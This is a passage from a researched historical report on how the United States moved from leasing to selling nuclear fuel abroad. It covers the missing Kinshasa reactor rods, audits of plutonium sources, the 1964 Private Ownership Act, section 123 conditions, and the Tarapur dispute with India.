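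The date of the theft is disputed; a 2006 American embassy cable published by Scoop put it in 1998. The cable listed 138 of 140 rods as remaining, but its breakdown by storage place adds up to 139. In 2007 a Congolese newspaper claimed that about 100 bars of uranium had gone missing over the years. World Nuclear News' *Uranium smuggling allegation in Congo* noted that the attorney general gave no figure. The IAEA's account of two missing rods is better supported, because one turned up.

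If the rods resembled those in the first load, each contained about 180 grams of uranium, for a total of about 360 grams. That is less than one-eightieth of the 31 kilograms that the AEC's 1954 formula gave for a small weapon at this enrichment.

Physical access also decided this case, but here thieves had it. American ownership of the uranium would not have secured the storeroom. Under lease terms, the Congo would have owed the AEC about $800 for the missing uranium, too little to give it much reason to guard the material. A lender checking its records might have noticed the loss, but according to the IAEA, its inspectors knew of it within a few years of the 1971 contract anyway.

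The loss did not end American supply either. In September 1990 the United States, the IAEA and Zaire, as the country was then called, concluded another fuel agreement, listed as the IAEA's *Project and Supply Agreement*. American officials may not have known that two rods were missing, or may have thought two were too few to justify cutting off the reactor.

None of these cases isolates the effect of a lease, because South Vietnam owned at least some of its fuel, the Congo very probably owned all of its own, and the terms in Iran are uncertain. They are better evidence about possession, since in all three, whoever controlled the building determined what happened to the fuel. The Dutch returns of 1957 and 1961 show only that a lease could get fuel back from a friendly government that was not trying to keep it.

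### Plutonium sources abroad

Auditors have examined more directly what American ownership meant in practice, though for smaller items than reactor fuel. From the 1950s to the 1970s, the United States provided other countries with sealed sources, small capsules of radioactive material used mainly to calibrate instruments. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Accounting for Sealed Sources of Nuclear Material Provided to Foreign Countries* (2002) counted 536 plutonium sources in 33 countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Israel and Pakistan, all listed in an old registry as government-owned. The United States supplied only about 2 to 3 kilograms of plutonium abroad, mostly in such sources.

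The auditors compared that registry's records for six countries with those in the government's main nuclear accounting system. The two roughly matched on what had gone where, but neither showed where the sources were now, what condition they were in or who looked after them. The registry listed the United States as owner, while the accounting system showed that title had passed to the recipients.

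After the auditors finished their fieldwork, an official told them that a check of five transactions supported the accounting system. So the United States may already have given up many of the sources that its registry listed as loans. But the sample was small, and the department had not finished reconciling the records.

The records had deteriorated for several reasons:

- The AEC required reports on sealed sources from the early 1970s but did not enforce the rule.
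- Staff entered old transactions from paper files in 1979 but never fully reconciled them with the registry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear material, had funded the registry, and work on it stopped in 1984 because of doubts about its usefulness.
- Agreements for cooperation did not require recipients to report where material was after export. Euratom's 15 member countries could move it among themselves without telling the United States.
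- International safeguards did not fully cover some sources because they contained so little material.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nonproliferation, objected to some of the findings, saying that tracking sources after export was not American policy and would require renegotiating agreements. Officials from several agencies argued that errors in the accounting system did not raise the risk of theft, because safeguards depend on the nonproliferation obligations attached to material, not on who owns it. That defense is reasonable for reactor fuel under regular inspection but less convincing for small sources that inspection may miss.

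The same accounting system showed negative balances at 193 foreign facilities, as if they had returned more material than they received. Officials blamed this partly on staff entering the wrong ownership codes when material came back, so recording ownership had added a source of error to the accounts.

In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the department still had no worldwide inventory of American-origin plutonium, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 36*.

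### Loans inside the United States

Foreign sovereignty explains only part of this failure, because the department had similar trouble with holders in the United States. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Management of Nuclear Materials Provided to Domestic Licensees* (2009) examined material lent or leased to American colleges, companies and other agencies. American law applied to all of these holders, and their loan terms resembled those abroad, including return at the holder's expense.

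The auditors picked 40 of these sites and found problems at 15. They did not choose the sites at random, so the proportion may not hold for the 101 that had such material in 2007. Waste processors could not confirm what had happened to 6,711 grams of special nuclear material listed in their accounts. During a one-time check of the records in 2004, the department had also written off 20,580 grams of enriched uranium and 45 grams of plutonium at the 40 sites. It had accepted the holders' figures without finding out where the missing material was. Much of this had probably been disposed of as waste, but the department could not confirm that from its records.

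In 1986, one college transferred a source containing 32 grams of plutonium to another college. The accounting system kept listing the source at the original college until 2004, when the department removed it from that college's account without adding it to the recipient's. The auditors found the source in a storage area, where it had been for more than twenty years without monitoring by its legal owner.

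Several ordinary failures caused this. Reorganizations had left some material with no office clearly responsible for it. Holders found the reporting rules confusing, and many small stocks fell below the NRC's reporting threshold. The department formally required periodic checks from August 2006 but had not carried out any by the time of the audit. Officials also said they had no authority to count the material on site, and proposed writing reporting requirements into future contracts. An owner could keep the right to check its material, as the AEC did in 1963 when it wrote inspection into its Dutch fuel lease, but the department had not done so for these loans.

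These audits do not show that the AEC kept poor accounts for leased reactor fuel. The Dutch records were precise, and a yearly bill depended on them. Officials had far less reason to keep looking for a forgotten source in a college storeroom. The government owned both the fuel and the source, but only the fuel lease gave it a regular occasion to check its property.

Even willing borrowers could have trouble returning material. Three of the holders the auditors contacted had material they no longer needed and wanted to return, some of it unused for more than 30 years. The department had not asked them about it, and two did not know how to arrange its return.

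## Why did the United States stop leasing fuel?

The *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965) describes the general U.S. policy abroad as leasing enriched uranium for research reactors and selling it for power reactors. The Commission had been selling fuel abroad for years before Congress changed the ownership law in August 1964, so it is too simple to say, as the usual account does, that the United States leased fuel until 1964 and sold it afterwards.

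### Fuel for power reactors

Power reactors needed much more uranium than research reactors. In February 1956, a year after setting aside 100 kilograms of U-235 for research reactors abroad, Eisenhower approved 40,000 kilograms of special nuclear material for power and research reactors at home and abroad, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *12th report Atomic Energy Commission*. Early power agreements with Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands each allowed up to 500 kilograms of U-235 over ten years. They required reprocessing in the United States or in a plant it had approved.

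The American offer of $12 a gram for recovered plutonium also mattered more for power reactors, because the plutonium they produced could noticeably affect their fuel costs. Even the 30-megawatt research design would have produced only about 220 grams a year, worth $2,640.

The largest arrangement was with Euratom, which then had six member countries. In November 1958 the two sides agreed to build power reactors of American types with a total capacity of about one million kilowatts. Most were to start by the end of 1963, and two could start as late as 1965. The plants would cost up to $350 million without their fuel, and the United States would lend up to $135 million of that. The text of the agreement, in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation with Euratom* (1959), committed the AEC to sell Euratom up to 30,000 kilograms of U-235, on these terms:

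- Euratom took title, in line with its founding treaty.
- Contracts could defer payment. If Euratom defaulted, it had to return enriched uranium to cover the unpaid part.
- The AEC would reprocess the spent fuel at its domestic prices, for as long as it offered this service to American operators. The recovered uranium and plutonium went back to Euratom unless the two sides agreed otherwise.
- If Euratom had more plutonium than it needed for peaceful uses, the IAEA had the first option to buy it. The United States would buy whatever the IAEA did not. This commitment covered at most the first ten years of a reactor's operation and ended by 1975 at the latest.

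The plutonium's price was its "fuel value", roughly what it was worth as a substitute for U-235 in a power reactor. Unlike Japan under its 1956 lease, Euratom could keep whatever plutonium it wanted and sell the rest.

In the Euratom Cooperation Act of 1958 (Title 42 of the U.S. Code), Congress authorized the "sale or lease" of uranium to Euratom, leaving the choice open. If Euratom did not pay in full on delivery, the United States had to obtain the equivalent of a first lien, a claim on the uranium that ranks ahead of other creditors' claims.

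By the end of 1964 the AEC had signed deferred-payment contracts for two reactors in Italy and one in France. Each covered twenty years of fuel and postponed payment for the first ten. For the customer's budget, this was close to a lease, because the utility received fuel without paying at the start. The United States could demand uranium back if the customer failed to pay, but that claim ended once the customer had paid.

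Through 1964 the AEC distributed $117.5 million worth of nuclear and related materials abroad. Ordinary sales accounted for $66.9 million, deferred-payment sales for $18.9 million and leases for $31.7 million. The two kinds of sales together made up 73% of the total value. These figures mostly cover the period before the new law.

### The Private Ownership Act

In March 1963, the AEC sent Congress a bill to end compulsory government ownership of special nuclear materials, after several years of informal discussion with industry and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee held hearings that summer and again in June 1964, and published the first set as *Private ownership of special nuclear materials* (1963). AEC officials and industry representatives testified in favor. President Lyndon Johnson signed the amended bill on August 26, 1964.

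The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act made private ownership legal at once but gave the industry almost nine years to adjust:

| Date | Change in the United States |
|---|---|
| August 26, 1964 | Private parties may own special nuclear material, and the AEC may sell it to them |
| January 1, 1969 | The AEC may begin enriching uranium that belongs to its customers |
| December 31, 1970 | Last day for new AEC leases of fuel to power reactors, and for the AEC's guarantee to buy their plutonium |
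| June 30, 1973 | Deadline for power-reactor operators to buy or return any fuel still on lease |

The last two deadlines applied to power reactors. The U.S. Code still lists "sale, lease, lease with option to buy, or grant" as ways to distribute material. The leasing ban covers only holders of commercial and power-demonstration licenses, so an American university with a research reactor could keep leasing fuel.

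The Act also canceled the government's title to material it owned only because of the old ownership rule, but preserved title based on any other lawful transaction. Fuel that the AEC itself had made and leased to Japan or the Netherlands therefore almost certainly remained American property, as the lease contracts provided.

The Act changed less for foreign customers than its name suggests. The executive branch had been able to sell abroad since the 1950s, and exports still required an agreement for cooperation. The Act did not require the AEC to stop leasing abroad. The main change for foreign customers was access to the new enrichment service. The Act also authorized the AEC to buy back uranium that a customer had bought but not used. The AEC could buy plutonium from foreign reactors that ran on its fuel while the domestic plutonium guarantee lasted.

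Congress was careful to keep control separate from ownership. The closing section of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved the government's power to impose guarantees and safeguards on exported material. Another amendment extended the government's stated purpose of controlling nuclear material to material "whether owned by the Government or others". According to notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that reprints customs and trade law, the same amendment added a reference to the government's ability to make and enforce agreements with other nations. Evidently, at least one drafter thought that giving up ownership might put this ability in doubt.

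### Toll enrichment

Under the old system, customers got both the uranium and its enrichment from the AEC. Under toll enrichment, the customer supplied the uranium, paid the AEC a fee to enrich it, and received a smaller quantity of enriched material. The AEC did not need to own that material at any point, so it did not have to choose between leasing and selling it.

The amount of uranium a customer had to bring follows from conservation of mass. All the U-235 that enters the plant must leave it, either in the product or in the depleted uranium left over. This gives

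F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

where F is the quantity of uranium supplied, P is the quantity of product, and f, p and w are the shares of U-235 in the supplied uranium, the product and the leftover uranium.

Suppose a utility wants 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3%, and the plant leaves 0.2% in the depleted uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.711% U-235, so the utility must bring

1,000 × (3 − 0.2) / (0.711 − 0.2) ≈ 5,480 kg

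A customer that supplied 5,480 kilograms of uranium for enrichment got back 1,000 kilograms of fuel-grade material, with about 4,480 kilograms of depleted uranium left over. The customer could buy the uranium from any mine, or a government could use uranium from its own mines.

The AEC could sign contracts before 1969 for enrichment to begin that year. In the meantime, it was willing to consider barter. It agreed in principle with Spain to accept Spanish natural uranium as part payment for the first load of enriched fuel for a power plant near Madrid. The quantity would match the natural uranium needed to produce that load, so the deal closely resembled toll enrichment, although it was legally a sale.

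The one exception was that the AEC could not enrich foreign uranium for American reactors to the extent that doing so would threaten the domestic uranium industry.

### The case for private ownership

The best evidence for why the law changed comes from the AEC and the President. The AEC published its account five months after the Act passed, so it is stronger evidence of what officials expected than of why they originally drafted the bill.

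The reason officials gave most openly was the growth of commercial nuclear power. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". In an April 1965 letter to the AEC's chairman, printed in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Major Activities in the Atomic Energy Programs* (1966), he wrote that nuclear energy should not be "a Government preserve". This was partly a political preference for private enterprise, but the industry had also changed. In the winter of 1963–64, a New Jersey utility chose a nuclear plant at Oyster Creek over coal and other fossil fuels, without financial help from the AEC.

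Oyster Creek made the argument easier to believe, though it cannot have prompted the bill, which the AEC had submitted months earlier. Even the coal industry agreed, for its own reasons, that reactors had matured. In May 1964 two coal organizations and the mine workers' union asked the AEC to declare ordinary water-cooled power reactors commercially proven, which would essentially have ended direct federal aid for new ones.

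The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's clearest financial argument for ending leasing was the cost of owning the fuel. Under the old rule, the government would have had to finance the uranium in every American power reactor, an investment the commission estimated might have reached three or four billion dollars by 1980.

Private ownership moved that cost to the utilities. The AEC expected it to add 0.2 to 0.4 mills, or hundredths of a dime, to the cost of a kilowatt-hour at most reactors. For a plant the size of Oyster Creek, at 515,000 kilowatts and running at 80% of capacity, the yearly cost would be:

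515,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 × $0.0002 ≈ $720,000

At the higher estimate, the extra cost would be about $1.4 million. Industry representatives supported the bill anyway. The AEC thought competition and the enrichment service would offset this cost in the 1970s, and the companies may have thought so too.

This argument does little to explain why the United States stopped leasing research fuel abroad, because ending those leases would barely have affected the federal budget. All the material the AEC had leased to foreign customers through 1964 was worth $31.7 million, or about 1% of the investment it hoped to avoid at home.

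Uranium mining was another stated concern. The AEC had committed to buying uranium only through 1970. Toll enrichment would give American mines a new market, since utilities would have to supply the uranium to be enriched.

The AEC may also have needed customers for its enrichment plants. In January and April 1964, Johnson announced cuts in enriched uranium production that would leave output 40% below earlier plans by 1968. Toll enrichment was due to start on January 1, 1969. This link is an inference from the timing, and the bill predates the cuts. In its account of the Act, the AEC did not describe toll enrichment as a way to use idle capacity.

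### Exports, long-term supply and safeguards

Three explanations concern foreign customers more directly, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The AEC wrote in a report that it expected its enrichment service to encourage nuclear power abroad and foreign sales of American-designed reactors that ran on enriched uranium. In the same report, it noted growing foreign competition in power reactors, fuel fabrication and reprocessing, but not in enrichment, which suggests that officials saw enrichment as an advantage they could use to sell reactors. The law generally barred the AEC from charging foreign buyers less than its published domestic rates, so officials had limited room to compete on the price of uranium and could more easily offer credit and a reliable enrichment service.

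This is good evidence of why the AEC wanted toll enrichment, but weaker evidence of why it moved away from leases, because the AEC was already selling most of the fuel it supplied abroad for power reactors.

Customers' wish for secure long-term supply may also have been a reason, though this is more of an inference. It fits the contracts well, since utilities plan power plants over decades and the AEC was offering twenty-year supply contracts in Europe. India's agreement for two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, ran for thirty years and covered fuel worth an estimated $100 million. Japan's general lease of October 1964, by contrast, lasted less than three years, and the AEC could raise its charges on 30 days' notice. A utility would have had good reason to avoid depending on those terms. But the AEC did not list security of supply among the Act's expected effects, and a long lease could in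 principle have provided it too.

Growing trust in safeguards is another explanation that fits the timing. In February 1964 the IAEA's board extended its inspection system to reactors above 100 megawatts of heat. That year ten countries signed agreements to move from American to IAEA inspection, as Japan had done in 1963. Yet the AEC did not offer this progress as a reason for private ownership. Johnson said only that the government would keep the control it needed. Inspection probably made it easier to give up ownership, without being the reason for doing so.

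A 1964 deal with Euratom suggests that the choice between leasing and selling had little to do with weapons at the time. The AEC planned to sell Euratom about 410 kilograms of plutonium for research on fast reactors, which use fast neutrons and can run on plutonium. It planned to lease the enriched uranium for the same program through 1967, with an option to buy. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium, so the amount being sold would have been enough for dozens. If officials had regarded title as an important safeguard, they would surely have kept it for the plutonium. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to spread the cost of a research program.

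### What was still on lease?

The Department of Energy has since described 1964 as the turning point, after which most agreements provided for sale. That is a reasonable summary of the trend, but leasing continued until at least 1970.

In 1964 the AEC announced that it would normally lease no more than $125,000 worth of material to any one new foreign facility. The limit applied to reactors and experimental assemblies that produced no usable power. Customers who wanted substantially more would be "encouraged" to buy the whole amount.

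The limit was generous for a small reactor. At South Vietnam's 1967 price of $2.252 a gram for 20% fuel, it would have covered:

$125,000 / $2.252 ≈ 55,500 g

That is 55.5 kilograms of uranium containing about 11 kilograms of U-235, nearly twice Argentina's 1955 limit. The fuel for a typical 5-megawatt research reactor contained 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium and would have cost roughly $45,000 to $68,000. So the new policy pushed only the larger research projects toward buying.

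Buyers could use their uranium and later return it for credit against future orders. In practice, they could still borrow the fuel, but returning it was now their choice.

Japan signed a new general lease on October 30, 1964, nine weeks after the Act became law. *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* (1964), in "The World and Japan" Database, repeated the title clause of the 1961 lease. The new lease ran until June 30, 1967, and also covered material already on lease, except under Japan's two earliest contracts. According to the accompanying letters, the expected users were research and materials-testing reactors. As in 1961, the two governments expected no difficulty if Japan later wanted to buy the fuel.

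Leasing still made financial sense for research. At the 1962 use charge of 4.75% a year, rent would take 21 years to add up to the full value of the fuel. Many research reactors burn little uranium, and an experimental assembly may burn almost none. An institute that needed fuel for a few years could lease it cheaply and keep its money for equipment. A power plant, by contrast, steadily consumes its fuel and would have to pay for the loss even under a lease. The AEC did not state this reasoning in 1964, but it matches the distinction the agency made between research and power.

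The 1964 lease gave the AEC little ability to check on the fuel it owned. Japan obtained a letter confirming that the audit clause covered only records and other documents. Japan would consider requests for physical inspection case by case. By then the IAEA had taken over safeguards in Japan, so the AEC may not have needed broader inspection rights of its own.

Japan signed another lease, the *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* (1970, "The World and Japan" Database), on September 25, 1970. The United States again kept title to the material, but the lease would end after only 97 days, on December 31, unless the parties extended it. It gave the AEC more access than before, including the right to see the material and take samples.

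The 1970 lease also covered the mixing of leased uranium with uranium that belonged to somebody else, which private ownership had made more likely. The 1961 lease had simply forbidden blending without the AEC's consent. Under the 1970 lease, if everyone involved agreed in writing within 120 days, the United States took title to a suitable share of the mixture. Otherwise, Japan was normally treated as having bought the leased uranium it had used, and title passed when it paid.

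The December deadline was also the date when the AEC had to stop offering new fuel leases to American power reactors. The Act did not impose that deadline on foreign research reactors, so the AEC seems to have chosen to bring its foreign leases into line with domestic policy. When Japan signed, the AEC had not decided whether foreign borrowers could keep their material after December. In an exchange of letters, the AEC confirmed that any such permission would apply equally to Japan. If the AEC refused, Japan expected a reasonable time to either buy the material or take it out of use in an orderly way and return it.

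The 1970 lease did not affect Japan's two oldest contracts, from 1956 and 1957. But when the AEC agreed in 1971 to supply new fuel for the Kinshasa reactor, it did so on the terms of a sale or gift.

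## What replaced ownership as a means of control?

A country that buys reactor fuel from the United States owns it, but usually may not reprocess or re-export it without American approval. Most buyers also accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, whoever supplied it. These obligations replaced much of the control that the leases provided and in some ways go further, but they do not include routine return of the fuel.

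### Inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Every other member must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a study by Congress's auditor, explains that each of these governments keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares where it is, and that IAEA inspectors visit those places to verify that none of it has gone to other uses.

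A fuel lease covered only the leased fuel, not uranium the borrower got from other sources. Inspection under the NPT covers all of a member's peaceful nuclear activities.

From a supplier's point of view, the treaty still leaves gaps. A country can stay out of it, as India has. Inspectors check quantities without recording which country supplied the material, and the IAEA normally keeps its findings confidential. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion, not to limit what a country holds, so a member may separate plutonium from its spent fuel and store it under inspection. A supplier that wants to prevent this must set its own conditions.

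### The conditions in section 123

Congress tightened the American conditions in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device. The 1954 law had required three guarantees from the recipient. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, as it now stands in the U.S. Code, lists nine provisions for civilian agreements:

- Safeguards continue for as long as the material stays under the recipient's control, even if the agreement ends.
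- A non-nuclear-weapon state must keep all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, or American supply stops.
- The recipient may not use the material for any nuclear explosive device or military purpose.
- The United States may require a non-nuclear-weapon state to return the material if it explodes a nuclear device or ends a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
- The recipient must keep the material physically secure.
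- It may not transfer the material to anyone else without American consent.
- It may not reprocess or enrich the material without prior American approval.
- It may store plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium (HEU) only in places the United States has approved.
- Anything it builds with sensitive American nuclear technology carries the same conditions.

The ban on "any nuclear explosive device" is broader than the old ban on weapons and military uses. India maintained that its nuclear activities were peaceful, and the new wording makes that argument irrelevant.

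The rule on reprocessing covers American fuel and also material that a country irradiates in an American-supplied reactor, even if the uranium came from somewhere else. Officials call all material under such conditions "U.S.-obligated".

The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements if insisting on it would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or security. An exempted agreement normally takes effect only if Congress votes for it, while an ordinary agreement covering larger reactors takes effect after sixty days of continuous session unless Congress votes against it. The latest amendment listed in the Code, from 2008, only added a duty to keep congressional committees informed of negotiations.

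### A right of return without a date

Japan's first lease required Japan to return the fuel by September 30, 1960, regardless of its conduct. Section 123 instead gives the United States a right to demand the fuel back, which it can choose to use only after a nuclear explosion or the end of a safeguards agreement. If neither happens, the buyer can keep the fuel, and the plutonium in it, indefinitely.

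The law does not list an ordinary breach of safeguards, such as hiding material from inspectors, as grounds for return. An agreement can go further than the law requires, as the 1963 agreement with India did.

A lease deadline would normally fall while the two governments were on good terms, but a demand to return fuel after a bomb test would go to a government that is among the least likely to comply.

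The United States would also need to know where the material was. In 1992 Congress asked for a report on American HEU abroad. By January 1993 officials had verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500, or about 7%. American and foreign figures matched in 22 cases and differed in 6, and in 8 cases the foreign partner did not reply in time. Officials had only 90 days, so the rest was not necessarily missing, but GAO found no sign that anyone had completed the verification by 2011.

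At that time the United States compared its nuclear accounts each year with only five of its partners. Japan's report was 69 pages long, while Euratom's covered 27 countries in a single page. Australia, a large uranium exporter, compared accounts each year with every partner.

The responsible agencies considered full tracking unwarranted and impractical, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gaps in U.S. Nuclear Tracking*. The Department of Energy cited IAEA inspection as an effective substitute. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about diversion, but inspection does not help a supplier that wants to recall its own fuel, because the IAEA does not record whose fuel it is.

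Physical security was no easier to check. None of the 27 American agreements in force in 2011 expressly gave US officials access to verify it, so they visited when the host country allowed it. Security met international guidelines on about half of their 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. But the AEC's 1963 lease with the Netherlands had let the AEC examine the buildings that held its fuel.

### The Tarapur agreement

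India's Tarapur power station tested most of these arrangements. The 1963 agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1964), covered two reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. It ran for thirty years from October 25, 1963, on these terms:

- The AEC would sell India all the enriched uranium the plant needed, up to a net 14,500 kilograms of U-235. The plant would use no other fuel, apart from material produced from American uranium.
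- India would own the uranium, but could hold only a full reactor load plus whatever both sides thought necessary for continuous operation.
- India could reprocess the spent fuel in its own plants "upon a joint determination of the Parties" that safeguards would work there.
- The United States had first option to buy any plutonium that India did not need for peaceful purposes.
- If India broke the safeguards terms and did not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and require the return of equipment and safeguarded material.

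The uranium allowance was 145 times the 100 kilograms of U-235 that Eisenhower had set aside in 1955 for small research reactors abroad. At this scale, the plutonium in the spent fuel was a serious concern.

In 1971 the IAEA took over inspection of the plant under an agreement with both governments. Three years later India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The return clause in the 1963 agreement applied to breaches involving Tarapur, so the test gave the United States no clear claim to the fuel there. Under the 1978 conditions, the explosion would have been enough to support a claim, regardless of where the plutonium came from.

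### The dispute over fuel supply

New American procedures began to delay deliveries in 1975. The 1978 law then gave foreign buyers until September 1980 to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and India refused. The fullest account of these events is a statement by India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, recorded in *Calling Attention to Matter of Urgent Public Importance* (1981).

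Chellaney (2010) writes in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* that the United States cut off supply in the mid-1970s. Rao describes a slower process, in which India was still receiving American fuel after the 1978 law.

A U.S. Senate committee held a hearing on two applications India had pending in 1980 for a total of about 38 tons of low-enriched uranium (LEU). President Jimmy Carter approved both in June 1980, overruling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Congress let his decision stand.

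Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, defended the sale before a House committee. He argued that if the United States refused, India would very likely consider itself free of its 1963 obligations and might then reprocess the American fuel it already had. An Indian member later read press reports of his testimony aloud in the Lok Sabha.

His argument exposes a weakness in using future sales to control fuel already delivered. The threat to stop selling fuel gives a buyer a reason to keep its promises, but carrying out the threat removes that reason. By 1980 India had more than a decade's worth of spent fuel at Tarapur, and the United States risked losing its influence over that fuel if it stopped sales.

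By April 1981, one of the two shipments had arrived. That month, US officials told an Indian delegation that US law left no hope of further supply, and suggested ending the agreement amicably.

### The two legal positions

Rao argued that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty and that a later American law could not change it retroactively. Some delays had been so long that they "almost amount to default". He told parliament that the spent fuel "belongs to us" and that there was nothing to discuss.

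The United States maintained that it had to follow its own law, whatever the 1963 agreement promised. It could claim a say over reprocessing without denying India's ownership.

The argument sharpened as the agreement neared its end in October 1993. In a press report from that year, reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, a spokesman for India's Atomic Energy Commission said that expiry would automatically lift international safeguards from Tarapur and leave India free to reprocess its property. An American official replied that the agreement allowed reprocessing only with American consent, which the United States had not given, and that expiry made no difference. The website is a weak source, but the Indian position it reports matches Rao's in 1981. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* had warned in the 1980s that, on India's reading, plutonium from Tarapur would be legally available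 for bombs from about 1993.

The agreement clearly supports India on title and the United States on the need for a joint decision before reprocessing in India. But that decision concerned whether safeguards could work, so India could argue that the United States could not refuse for other reasons. The agreement also set a thirty-year term without saying that any of India's promises would outlast it. The 1978 conditions address both problems by requiring prior approval for reprocessing and by requiring safeguards to continue after the agreement ends.

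### New suppliers, old spent fuel

The 1963 agreement barred fuel from any supplier but the United States, so switching suppliers required American cooperation. The two governments amended the agreement through an exchange of notes on November 30, 1982, recorded in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America*, and France took over as supplier.

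Because of the change, India also learned to do more of the work itself. The United States had sent finished fuel rods, but France sent uranium hexafluoride, which a plant in Hyderabad turned into powder, pressed into pellets and loaded into rods. Business India (1993) called this a major advance in India's ability to make fuel.

France joined the NPT in 1992 and pressed India to accept inspection of all its nuclear sites. India refused again, and France stopped supplying fuel when the contract ended in October 1993. China and Russia later supplied fuel for the Tarapur plant. Nearly two decades of pressure made Tarapur's fuel supply less secure without closing the plant or persuading India to open its other sites to inspection.

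The spent fuel stayed in India, at Tarapur. Chellaney, in *Bribes for Nuclear Deal*, written after the Fukushima accident of 2011, says it had been piling up for over four decades because the United States would neither take it nor let India reprocess it. If so, India did not use the freedom to reprocess that it had claimed from 1993, and the plutonium remained in the spent fuel. Business India reported in 1993 that the country had adequate reprocessing facilities, so it probably did not lack the capacity. India may have been deferring to the American objection, or it may not have wanted to upset future suppliers.

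### What India obtained in 2010

Memories of Tarapur shaped the next agreement, which took effect in December 2008. India expected to build 10,000 megawatts of American-supplied reactors, about 26 times Tarapur's capacity. Indian officials told Varadarajan (2009) that any uncertainty about permission to reprocess would be a deal breaker.

Washington at first resisted giving India long-term consent to reprocessing in advance, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Moving Forward on the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (2010). It then gave that consent in the agreement and settled the procedures in 2010. The Arms Control Association's *India, U.S. Agree on Terms for Reprocessing* explains that the consent lasts for the agreement's full forty years, so India need not ask each time. In return, India must reprocess the fuel in new, dedicated facilities under IAEA safeguards. The Congressional Research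 Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* noted that India had not yet built the two plants planned for this.

India obtained these terms without joining the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, had exempted India from some of its guidelines in 2008 at the urging of the United States. The Carnegie Endowment criticized the exemption, arguing that it signaled to developing countries that the treaty was no longer the cornerstone of nuclear trade.

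### The Euratom exception

Before India, only Japan and the members of Euratom had advance American consent to reprocess, according to Harvey, in *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*. Euratom's earlier terms were more favorable. A 1962 amendment had provided for American approval of reprocessing in European plants, but the agreement in force after 1978 gave the United States no right to refuse. Members could reprocess American-origin fuel within the Community without asking, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994).

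This conflicted with the 1978 law, which allowed two years to renegotiate. The two sides did not reach a new agreement in that time, and the United States had no right to demand one. From 1980 the President signed an order every year to let nuclear exports continue. When the law passed, a House committee had warned that prolonging the exemption would set "an unfortunate precedent".

India and Euratom both failed to meet the 1978 law's requirements, but only Euratom received a waiver year after year, partly because it had more bargaining power. By 1994 Euratom negotiated for twelve countries, and its members could obtain HEU from within the Community, while Tarapur was a single plant that the 1963 agreement tied to one supplier. The risks also differed, since India had tested a nuclear device and refused inspection of some of its sites, whereas Euratom's shortcoming was a missing clause in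 an agreement with American allies.

The United States gained leverage only when the agreement neared its expiry in December 1995, because significant nuclear trade would have had to stop without a replacement. The new agreement made reprocessing subject to American consent, as the law required, but gave Euratom that consent in advance. This put the United States in a firmer legal position, but it did not expect reprocessing to stop. The official assessment accompanying the agreement in 1995 forecast that Europe and Japan would separate 250 tons of U.S.-obligated plutonium over the next ten to twenty years.

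### Leases and consent rights compared

Consent rights are much cheaper for the supplier than leasing. Under a lease, the AEC paid for the uranium up front and had to handle it again when the lease ended. India bought the Tarapur fuel and had to store the spent fuel itself. The supplier's main expense is keeping track of the material its rights cover, and American officials were reluctant to do even that in detail. Agreements are reciprocal, so facility-by-facility accounting with Australia would have required the United States to report on hundreds of American sites holding Australian material.

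Enforcement is harder to compare because leases and consent rights impose different obligations. A borrower has to load its spent fuel into containers and ship it across an ocean, while a buyer subject to consent rights only has to refrain from reprocessing. The buyer's obligation is easier to meet, and a country can comply for decades without conceding that it has to. But a veto over reprocessing does not remove spent fuel from storage. A lease would have given the United States a claim to the spent fuel at Tarapur, although the claim would have been of little use if the United States was unwilling to take the fuel.

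Neither arrangement lets the supplier seize anything. Both depend on the recipient wanting something more from the supplier, whether fuel, reactors or good relations.

Recipients have generally found it easier to own fuel with conditions attached than to lease it, at least for power stations. Euratom and India both held title to their fuel. India came to resent having to ask permission with no assurance of an answer. Advance consent largely removes that grievance, but the supplier can then no longer judge each case. The supplier can still reserve the right to suspend its consent unilaterally, as Chellaney notes the United States did with India.

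## What happened when the United States stopped taking fuel back?

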